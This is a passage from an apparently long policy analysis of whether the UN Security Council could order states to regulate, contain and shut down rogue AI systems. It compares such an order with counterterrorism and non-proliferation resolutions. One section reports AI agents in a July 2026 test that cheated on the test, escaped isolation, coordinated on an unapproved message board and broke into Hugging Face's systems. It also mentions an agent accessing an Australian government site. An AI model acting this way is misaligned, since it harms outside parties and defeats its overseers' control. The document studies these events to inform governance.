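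The Ebola resolution is a much weaker precedent for giving orders. The finding is in the preamble, while in the numbered paragraphs the Council "encourages", "calls on" and "urges". It "decides" only to keep the matter on its agenda. Pavone (2016) concluded in *Infectious Diseases as a New Threat to International Peace and Security* that the resolution was less revolutionary than many scholars thought. Burci and Quirin, who were lawyers at the World Health Organization (WHO), point out that enforcement measures had no particular "targets" in this case.

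Rogue AI differs from Ebola because states can regulate the companies that develop AI systems and run them on servers. But in 2014 the Council could urge states to follow the WHO's existing recommendations on the outbreak. It has no comparable agreed technical advice on rogue AI, so it would have to write the details itself or leave them to governments.

The Council's response to COVID-19 shows that a finding of a threat to the peace depends little on the size of the danger. The pandemic reached nearly every country, yet in resolution 2532, of July 2020, the Council called it only "likely to endanger" peace, a phrase from the part of the Charter on settling disputes. Pavone, in *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, attributes the Council's delay to a quarrel between China and the United States over the source and name of the virus. The two would have even more reason to quarrel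 over an AI system that had escaped from a laboratory in either country.

### Computing power, payments and lists

The main orders of resolution 1373 could be adapted as follows.

| Resolution 1373 | Hypothetical clause on rogue AI |
|---|---|
| 1(b): criminalise terrorist financing | Make suppliers of computing power identify large customers; criminalise knowingly supplying a rogue system |
| 1(c): freeze assets | Suspend the accounts, servers and payments that a rogue system uses |
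| 2(c): deny safe haven | Make hosting companies shut down copies and keep the evidence |
| 2(e): make terrorist acts serious crimes | Give developers and operators duties of testing, containment and shutdown |
| 2(b) and 3(a): warn other states and exchange information | Make companies report incidents, and pass warnings on |
| 6: set up a committee to monitor compliance | Set up a committee with technical assessors |

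An AI system needs computing power more directly than it needs money, so the closest equivalent to the financing offence is a ban on knowingly supplying a rogue system with computing power. Prosecutors could rarely use it, because a cloud company rents servers to thousands of customers and often cannot see what they run, and a rogue system might be using a stolen account.

The rules for banks would carry over better. States could make cloud companies identify their large customers, keep records and report suspicious use. Few companies can supply the thousands of specialised chips needed to train a leading model, so regulators would supervise far fewer firms than in finance. But running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it. A threshold low enough to cover a copy running on a modest rented machine would also cover every small business that rents a server. Cloud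 companies might also drop small customers, as banks did with charities.

Payments need fewer new rules, because banks and cryptocurrency exchanges should already know who opened any account a rogue system uses. Existing rules work less well for cryptocurrency that people hold without an exchange.

An order to suspend servers "without delay" could be more effective than a freeze on money, because software stops when the machine it runs on stops. A mistaken suspension would also do more damage than a mistaken freeze, because a clinic that loses its server may lose its patients' records the same day, while a person whose bank account is frozen can apply for money to buy food.

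Of the counterterrorism measures, the sanctions list would work least well against rogue AI. The 1267 committee identifies people by their names, birth dates and passports. An AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, known as its weights. A committee could publish a digital fingerprint of the file, but changing a single number would change the fingerprint, and anyone with access to the file can copy it. A model has no property to freeze, and the threat of being listed would not deter it. The NYU Center on International Cooperation observes that the Council was built to deal with "identifiable actors". A list could still name people and companies that knowingly keep a rogue system running, since they have bank accounts and passports.

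### Hosting

In place of 1373's duty to deny safe haven, the resolution would require states to make hosting companies shut down any copy of a rogue system once they had notice of it. Every server is on some state's territory, so in principle a government has the authority to do this. Article 41 of the Charter also gives some support, because it lets the Council interrupt "means of communication", and Security Council Report notes that this language has been cited to justify measures against digital networks.

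A shutdown order would be harder to carry out than the arrest of a fugitive, because copies of a model can run in twenty countries at once. If nineteen governments shut down the copies in their countries, the remaining copy could still do harm and be copied again. For the order to work, almost every state would have to act within hours. Resolution 1373 never set such a demanding test, and most states took years to pass strong laws. Some copies might also run on hacked computers without the owners' knowledge.

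States have accepted two relevant voluntary norms in General Assembly talks on cybersecurity. The first is that they should not knowingly let others use their territory for "internationally wrongful acts" by digital means, and the second is that they should respond when another state asks for help with an attack on its critical infrastructure. The Council could make these norms binding, much as it did with parts of the Financing Convention. But in international law only a state, or someone whose conduct counts as a state's, can commit an internationally wrongful act. The first norm therefore wouldn't cover an AI system acting on no one's behalf, and the drafters would have to rewrite it.

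### Developers, and the comparison with resolution 1540

Resolution 1373 relies heavily on criminal law, which is suited to punishing people who intend harm. Courts cannot punish software, and its developers usually will not have intended the harm it caused. States would need rules requiring developers to test models before use, isolate dangerous tests, guard the weights, and be able to shut systems down. States could fine companies that broke these rules even if the companies intended no harm.

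*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the precautionary principle and the human right to life already oblige states to regulate AI under international law. If that is right, the Council would only be spelling out an existing duty. Its resolution would still legally bind governments that reject the paper's argument and would otherwise ignore it.

Resolution 1540 is a better model than resolution 1373 for this part. It requires states to account for sensitive materials, secure them and control their export. Drafters could adapt these duties to cover model weights and the largest computing centres.

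Model weights are harder to control than nuclear material because they can be copied. An inspector can weigh enriched uranium and find that some is missing, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. The thief can also send the copy abroad without going through customs, and once a developer has published a model's weights, no government can recall them. Advanced chips are easier to control because they are physical and come from few factories, but most are used for ordinary work.

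Resolution 1540 would not fill the gap, because it covers only technology connected with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery. Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, argues that the resolution does not account for intangible AI technology with both civilian and military uses. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, considers how the resolution might develop in response to military AI. Both focus mainly on AI in weapons, but a rogue system might do damage without weapons.

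### Incident reports and technical assessors

Clause 2(b) relies on governments to warn one another, but with AI the developer usually learns of trouble first. A resolution would therefore have to make governments require companies to report trouble and then pass on what other states need to know. A UN directory of contact points for cyber incidents already gives states a channel for such warnings. According to Security Council Report, 121 states had named contacts by January 2026, leaving 72 UN members without one.

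The hardest part to draft would be the definition of what companies must report. If they had to report only serious harm to outsiders, warnings would come too late to prevent it. If they had to report every unauthorised action by an AI system, officials might receive far more reports than they could read. Attackers could also learn from detailed reports which weaknesses to look for, so governments would have to limit who saw them.

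Assessors of rogue AI would have to examine companies' computer systems and test records, whereas CTED's experts deal mainly with governments. Few people who don't already work for an AI company can do this. The General Assembly set out the terms of an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The panel could help write technical standards, but its task is to report on the science, not to inspect companies. In 2023, Guterres supported the idea of an AI watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But nuclear inspectors mostly look for materials and equipment, which are harder to hide than a model's behaviour during a test.

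### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents built by the San Francisco company OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards and had meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers elsewhere, and no human directed them to attack anyone. They obtained a limited amount of private data. About 700 agents took part over six days, according to an outside investigation reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board that nobody had approved.

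OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in, including an alert on 27 June (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff on call let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, then fixes some weaknesses and resumes testing |
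| 10–13 July | Agents find Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert, begins stopping the tests and connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

The attack on Hugging Face may not count as rogue AI, since that depends on whether OpenAI could readily have stopped the agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that the agents escaped OpenAI's control, and they certainly acted without authorisation. But OpenAI began shutting down the tests as soon as it investigated the alert of 19 July, so the agents had gone on for so long mainly because the people able to stop them didn't understand what was happening. A resolution that covered only systems nobody can switch off might have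 missed this case, so the definition would also have to include systems whose developer has not noticed what they are doing.

The duties would have fallen mainly on the United States, because it has jurisdiction over both companies. Warnings through the UN would therefore have been largely unnecessary. OpenAI says credentials were taken from Hugging Face servers in four regions, so other countries may have had a minor part.

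Most of the clauses would have made no difference. OpenAI supplied the computing power itself, and a check on large customers would have found a well-known company. Listing the main model would have been pointless because OpenAI quarantined its weights. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which people outside the company could also use, played a smaller part, and listing that model would mostly have hurt its lawful users. The agents had also gained a foothold in a customer's application on Modal, another cloud company. A duty to shut down hosts on notice would have applied there, but nobody knew enough to give notice.

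The duties on developers would have mattered most, but their effect would have depended on their wording. A law requiring "appropriate effective" isolation, a phrase from resolution 1540, would probably have changed nothing, because OpenAI already had controls meant to isolate the agents. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company blamed a failure of alignment (the models' tendency to behave as intended) as much as a failure of security. A stricter rule might have required the company to stop a test whenever agents reached the internet without permission, and to find out why before resuming. That rule would have applied in late May, about six weeks before the break-in.

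A reporting duty would have had the same problem. If it applied only after outsiders had been harmed, OpenAI would have had to report on about 20 July, and it told Hugging Face and the public by the next day anyway. A duty triggered by unauthorised internet access would have required OpenAI to report in May. But the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know what the other team had seen, so a duty on the company would have worked only if it also required staff to report such observations to their leaders.

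Outside assessors arrived only afterwards. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact their report, though METR says the company removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. A UN team modelled on CTED would have needed the American government's consent to visit, and might have come years before or after the relevant test.

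The United States could therefore have obeyed a resolution modelled on 1373 by passing an AI safety law, and the intrusion might still have happened. The useful parts would have been precise rules on when to stop a test and when to report, the kind of detail the Council left to governments in 2001.

### Insiders instead of outsiders

Al-Qaida was an outsider to all five permanent members, but most leading AI developers are based in the United States or China. These two governments would be writing duties for companies they want to succeed and whose technology their armed forces need. The Geneva Graduate Institute says the United States leads investment in military AI by working with Silicon Valley companies.

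Two national laws, one American and one Chinese, could cover most of the companies that build the most capable models. This weakens the main argument for using the Security Council, which is that national laws leave gaps. The Council is more useful for duties that a few states can't carry out alone, such as shutting down copies of a rogue AI, passing on warnings and stopping developers from moving to a country without rules.

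American and Chinese delegates would always sit on the committee that would assess how well their own governments supervised AI companies, and if it worked by consensus, either country could hold up a critical report.

The drafters would also have to decide whether to cover governments' own AI systems. If they copied resolution 1540, which covers only those "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", the permanent members could argue that the new resolution did not apply to their military systems. Yet a military system that has stopped following its operators' instructions is arguably no longer acting under anyone's authority, and it could have access to weapons.

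## Whether the permanent members would adopt a resolution on rogue AI

If a binding resolution on rogue AI came to a vote today, the United States would probably veto it. In September 2026 it told the Security Council that it opposed new global structures to constrain AI. A disaster could change that position, but this would depend largely on where the AI system had come from.

### Three years of meetings

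Britain held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. According to Arab News, China said at the meeting that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. The United States convened the second meeting in December 2024, which Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired the next one on 24 September 2025. It was the Council's first open debate on AI, so states outside the Council could speak.

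At that debate the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, urged the Council to "govern the age of AI", as it had once dealt with nuclear weapons, according to a United Nations summary. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told members that scientists still don't know how to build AI that will always follow instructions. He added that countries that distrust one another would need technical ways to verify any agreement (automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025)).

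None of these meetings produced a binding text. According to Security Council Report, the Council had adopted only one document devoted to technology by March 2026. Switzerland drafted that document, a presidential statement of October 2024 in which the Council promised to take scientific advances into account more systematically. On 31 December 2025 four members, including France, issued a joint statement on AI and security, but the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that the statement contains no position on how to govern AI.

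### What the witnesses asked for in September 2026

France convened another formal meeting on 23 September 2026, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. A European diplomat told Reuters beforehand that the main aim was to draw attention to the practical risks of losing control of AI, according to The Standard's *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. The diplomat thought these risks fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate" and worried that algorithms interacting with each other could one day start a war.

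ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". He wanted publicly accountable governments to help make the most important decisions. An OpenAI executive had said the day before that Altman would ask for benchmarks to measure what AI systems can do and how good companies' safeguards are.

Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, made more specific proposals. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), he suggested narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation methods that keep up with the technology and common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)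 adds that he called for international reporting of serious safety incidents.

Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had suffered the break-in by OpenAI's agents that July, also asked for stronger standards on monitoring and disclosing incidents. But he thought the biggest risk was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI, and he warned against making decisions out of fear. Bengio, now co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, called the dangers "real and imminent" and said no Council member could contain them alone.

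As far as the press reported, none of the four asked for a Chapter VII order. The Council could turn testing standards and incident reports into legal duties, but governments could also agree on them outside the Council. The executives also had their own interests. Common testing standards suit companies that can already afford the tests, and Delangue's business depends on models that anyone can download.

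### How the five governments answered

The United States gave the clearest refusal. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or constrain it with a new global structure. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he told the Council, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He thought the Council should limit itself to sharing good practices so that states could build their own expertise. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay ahead.

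Kratsios has a point about how little is understood, since a detailed rule written now could easily be wrong. But the same ignorance is a reason to build the systems cautiously, as Bengio argues. Trump's objection about competition would remain even if the science improved. The American position is also fairly new. In March 2024 the United States drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, so a later president could well change course again.

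**China's** ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and international cooperation. He also accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and asked countries to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies win users abroad partly by publishing their models. China would therefore gain from UN rules that made AI safer and discouraged technology blockades but did not restrict open models.

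Nobody has yet tested how strict a rule China would accept for itself. In 2024 it declined to endorse a "blueprint for action" on responsible military AI, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute. A duty to admit foreign assessors to a Chinese laboratory would be much harder for it to accept.

**Russia's** views are better documented from other occasions. It has questioned whether AI in general falls within the Council's mandate, warned of Western bias, and prefers forums with more members. In 2024 it was the only permanent member to vote against a General Assembly committee text on military AI, which passed by 165 votes to two, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Russia's ambassador to the UN has said he sees no reason for additional limits on military AI.

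Russia has a practical reason to keep technology off the Council's agenda, since the discussion can turn to its own conduct. In March 2020 Estonia, Britain and the United States raised a large cyberattack on Georgia in the Council and then publicly blamed Russian military intelligence, an accusation Russia denied. However, Russia does not always object to the forum. When the Council met in September 2024 about exploding communication devices in Lebanon, Russia encouraged the Lebanese to use the UN's directory of contacts for cyber incidents.

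**Britain and France** want international rules. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies were right that preventing disaster could not be left to them. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global safety standards. Barrot compared AI to the atom and said the international community must now regulate it. Most of the leading developers are in other countries, so international rules would give both governments a say they otherwise lack. The press reports mention no proposal from either government for a binding Council resolution.

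### The vote on Russia's draft

In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The members split fifteen months later over a resolution Russia introduced to support both bodies.

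The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN's press release of 25 November 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian reports, including 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), give 42 abstentions and quote Russia's mission as saying the vote took place on 24 November. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

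According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the draft opposes letting a few countries and companies monopolise AI, calls for wider access for developing nations and excludes military uses (*Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative*, 2026). China, India and Brazil voted for it. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Britain said the vote itself showed a lack of consensus. Ireland, speaking for the European Union and therefore for France, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before its substantive talks had begun.

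This vote is weak evidence about how the five permanent members would treat a resolution on rogue AI. The text was non-binding and mostly about development, and several opponents objected to procedure, as Canada said explicitly, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand. Russia's sponsorship may also have lost it votes. According to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026), 140 countries supported a Chinese text on AI cooperation, also meant to help developing countries, that the Assembly adopted in July 2024. Even so, China and Russia were on the opposite side from the three Western permanent members over two bodies that the Assembly had created without a vote.

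### A resolution before any disaster

Suppose Britain and France circulated a draft in 2027, modelled on resolution 1540, that ordered every state to make AI developers test and contain their systems. The United States would gain the most from a veto, because American companies would bear much of the cost. It might not have to cast one if the sponsors dropped the draft first. China would gain from a veto only if the draft allowed inspections or restricted open models. Otherwise it could support the text and leave the Americans to oppose it alone. Russia could object that the subject belongs in the General Assembly, but it has fewer leading AI companies to protect.

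A veto would also carry little political risk at this stage, because there would be no victims yet and an American president could tell voters that he had stopped foreigners from holding back an American industry.

An American government that dislikes UN bodies could in principle accept a resolution modeled on Resolution 1540, which told states to write their own laws and left enforcement to them. A UN body would only collect reports, and the approach would fit with Kratsios's view that states should build up their own expertise. But Trump told the Assembly that he would encourage AI and "not rein it in", and a duty to test and contain AI systems would restrict their developers no matter who enforced it.

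An American law on AI safety would do more than any argument at the UN to change this. Once American companies had to meet a costly standard at home, their government would want Chinese competitors to meet it too. Something similar happened after the United States banned its companies from bribing foreign officials in 1977. The ban put them at a disadvantage, so the government pressed other rich countries until they signed a treaty against such bribery in 1997. But that took twenty years, and the treaty did not include China.

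A prior agreement between the United States and China would also help, because the other three permanent members would find it awkward to block a text those two had agreed on. Without a new American law or such an agreement, the Council is very unlikely to adopt a binding resolution in advance.

### After a disaster that nobody can trace

Suppose that copies of an AI system disable hospital networks in a dozen countries, and nobody can say who built or launched it. None of the five permanent members would have an obvious reason to protect the system, just as none was protecting Al-Qaida in 2001. A government that vetoed an order to shut it down would gain little and would raise suspicion that it was hiding something. The Council is more likely to act in this situation than in the other two.

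The members' response would depend, though, on whether the system was known to be stateless or its source was merely unknown. If investigators had shown that it answered to nobody, the members could treat it somewhat like an epidemic. If they had no idea where it came from, governments with large AI industries would worry that the search might lead to them. China and the United States might quarrel over its origin, as they did over the origin of COVID-19. Cyberattacks can lead to the same kind of dispute because, as Security Council Report points out, the evidence is often scattered across several countries and attackers can leave false clues. China or the United States could therefore gain from vetoing an international investigation, even while supporting a shutdown of the system.

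The most likely text would order states to shut down copies of the rogue system, keep the evidence and warn one another. It would probably include little about how companies develop AI. China would resist limits on publishing models, even if the rogue system turned out to be a modified copy of a published one, and the United States would resist anything that slowed its companies.

The Council might also have to act quickly, because a government might withdraw its support if the model were traced to a developer in its country before the vote. Investigators would have a good chance of tracing it, since somebody trained it and most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face intrusion became public five days after the intrusion did, whereas the Council took seventeen days to adopt resolution 1373.

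A resolution adopted seventeen days after a disaster would also come too late to stop the AI system that caused it, and would mainly help with later disasters. According to EconoTimes, the Microsoft executive Frederick Humphries told the Council in November 2026 that the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack is now under 24 hours.

Agreement would be less likely if the damage were modest or fell mostly on countries outside the Council. It would also be less likely if the sponsors insisted on including an inquiry or limits on open models in the same resolution as the shutdown order. They would do better to leave those measures for a second resolution, even though it might never pass.

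### After a disaster traced to a permanent member's company

If investigators trace the disaster to a company in a permanent member's territory, that member's government would gain a great deal by vetoing a condemnation, an order to pay compensation, or sanctions on one of its most valuable companies. The Charter would not prevent this, because Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling disputes peacefully, but not when it votes on measures under Chapter VII.

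Two smaller incidents give some idea of what to expect. The Council's discussion of the cyberattack on Georgia in 2020 produced no formal outcome. On the day of the September 2026 meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files, according to The Business Times. Australia is a close American ally, yet in the Council that same day, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI. The incident evidently didn't change American policy, but it is hard to infer from this how Washington would respond to one that killed thousands of people.

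A resolution that punished the company or blamed its government would almost certainly fail. One that set general rules for all developers and named nobody would have a better chance. After a disaster caused by an American company, Congress would be under heavy pressure to pass a law, and the reasoning about bribery would then apply. The US government might also prefer a text that treated the disaster as everyone's problem.

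If an American company were at fault, China could insist on naming the company in the preamble, which the United States would refuse. The United States would surely make the same demand if the company were Chinese. China could also veto rules on developers because they would burden its own companies, even though an American company was at fault. The outcome would be different for a British or French company, since neither country has cast a veto since 1989 and both already say they want rules.

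The permanent members could therefore adopt general rules in this situation, but probably only some time after the home country had passed its own law, and only if that country's rivals stopped trying to assign blame in the text.

### What the five might accept instead

| Outcome | Who has to agree | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Council ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Nine members, with no veto | All states |
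| Presidential statement | All fifteen members | Nobody |
| US–China incident channel | Two governments | Those two, politically |
| G20 safety standards | The G20's members, by consensus | Those members, politically |

Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons has the best chance of becoming a Council order. Like the terrorism resolutions, it would mainly target people none of the five permanent members wants to protect. All five belong to the treaty that bans biological weapons, and in September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce that treaty with an AI verification system. At least one state has suggested that the Council consider something like resolution 1540 for AI in private hands, according to Security Council Report.

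A ban alone would add almost nothing, however, because resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw private biological weapons. It would be more useful to require developers to test whether their models can help someone design a pathogen, and to block that help if so. This requirement would revive the American objection in a milder form. Open models would also be a problem, because people who download them can often remove their safeguards.

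Biological weapons are a contentious subject in the Council too. In November 2022 Russia asked it to investigate claims about American-backed biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the three Western permanent members voted against the proposal. Even a good ban on biological weapons would not cover a rogue AI system that attacked a power grid.

A presidential statement may be no easier to adopt than a resolution, because any of the fifteen members can block one. In 2021 Estonia gave up on a statement about cybersecurity because members disagreed over how international law applies online and whether the Council would be interfering with the General Assembly's work. The statement of October 2024 shows that members can agree on sufficiently general wording. In a new statement, the Council might say that the loss of control over an AI system can threaten international peace, and the drafters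 of a later resolution could build on that wording.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) argues that the Council's repeated debates are gradually helping to form customary international law on AI. That may be true of ideas that states already repeat, such as human control over weapons, but the process is slow. The Council first debated small arms as a separate subject in 1999 and did not adopt a resolution on them until 2013.

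The United States and China, which have most of the leading AI developers, have started talking directly. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September 2026, their governments had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. The United States announced an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" the next day, Axios reported. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The next exchange was due by November.

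For now this channel is more useful than anything the Council is likely to adopt. If a rogue American system attacked a Chinese power station, a quick call could keep China from treating it as a deliberate American attack. But a government can only report what it knows, and in July OpenAI itself took days to understand what its agents were doing. Either side might also keep quiet about an embarrassing incident. The other 191 UN members would hear only what the two chose to tell them.

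Miliband's plan for the G20 would involve more governments, including all five permanent members and several large developing countries. Any standards would be voluntary, and the United States could refuse to join a consensus there as easily as it could veto a resolution in the Council.

### Reasons not to want a binding mandate

Even someone who takes rogue AI seriously could hope that the Council never issues such an order, partly because the technology changes much faster than the Council can. A rule based on how much computing power a model needs might be out of date in three years, and a single permanent member could then block its repeal. If the Council gave the rule an expiry date, a single permanent member could block its renewal. The Council could also let a technical body set the computing limits, if the five permanent members could agree on its members.

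Another objection is that a Council order would leave most countries with no part in writing the rules. Brazil has told the Council that it should be ready to respond to incidents but that governments should not "over-securitise" AI by concentrating the discussion there. Many developing countries already fear being left behind. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft in November because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the next global dialogue.

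Badly written restrictions could also hurt defenders. Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese AI model to help fight off OpenAI's agents, because comparable American tools had more restrictions. An order that made every developer restrict its models heavily might have left his company without a suitable model.

The risk of repression is at least as serious. Governments used loose definitions of terrorism against their critics, and they could use a loose definition of "rogue AI" the same way. A ministry that disliked a foreign chatbot's answers about its president might declare the system out of control and order hosting companies to remove it. A narrow definition would help, but the Council left terrorism undefined in 2001 and might leave "rogue AI" undefined to get a quick vote.

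These objections are much stronger against permanent, detailed duties on developers than against a short order to shut down copies of a system that has already caused serious harm in several countries. Such a shutdown requires every country to act, and a voluntary standard would give nobody a legal right to demand that a reluctant government take part.
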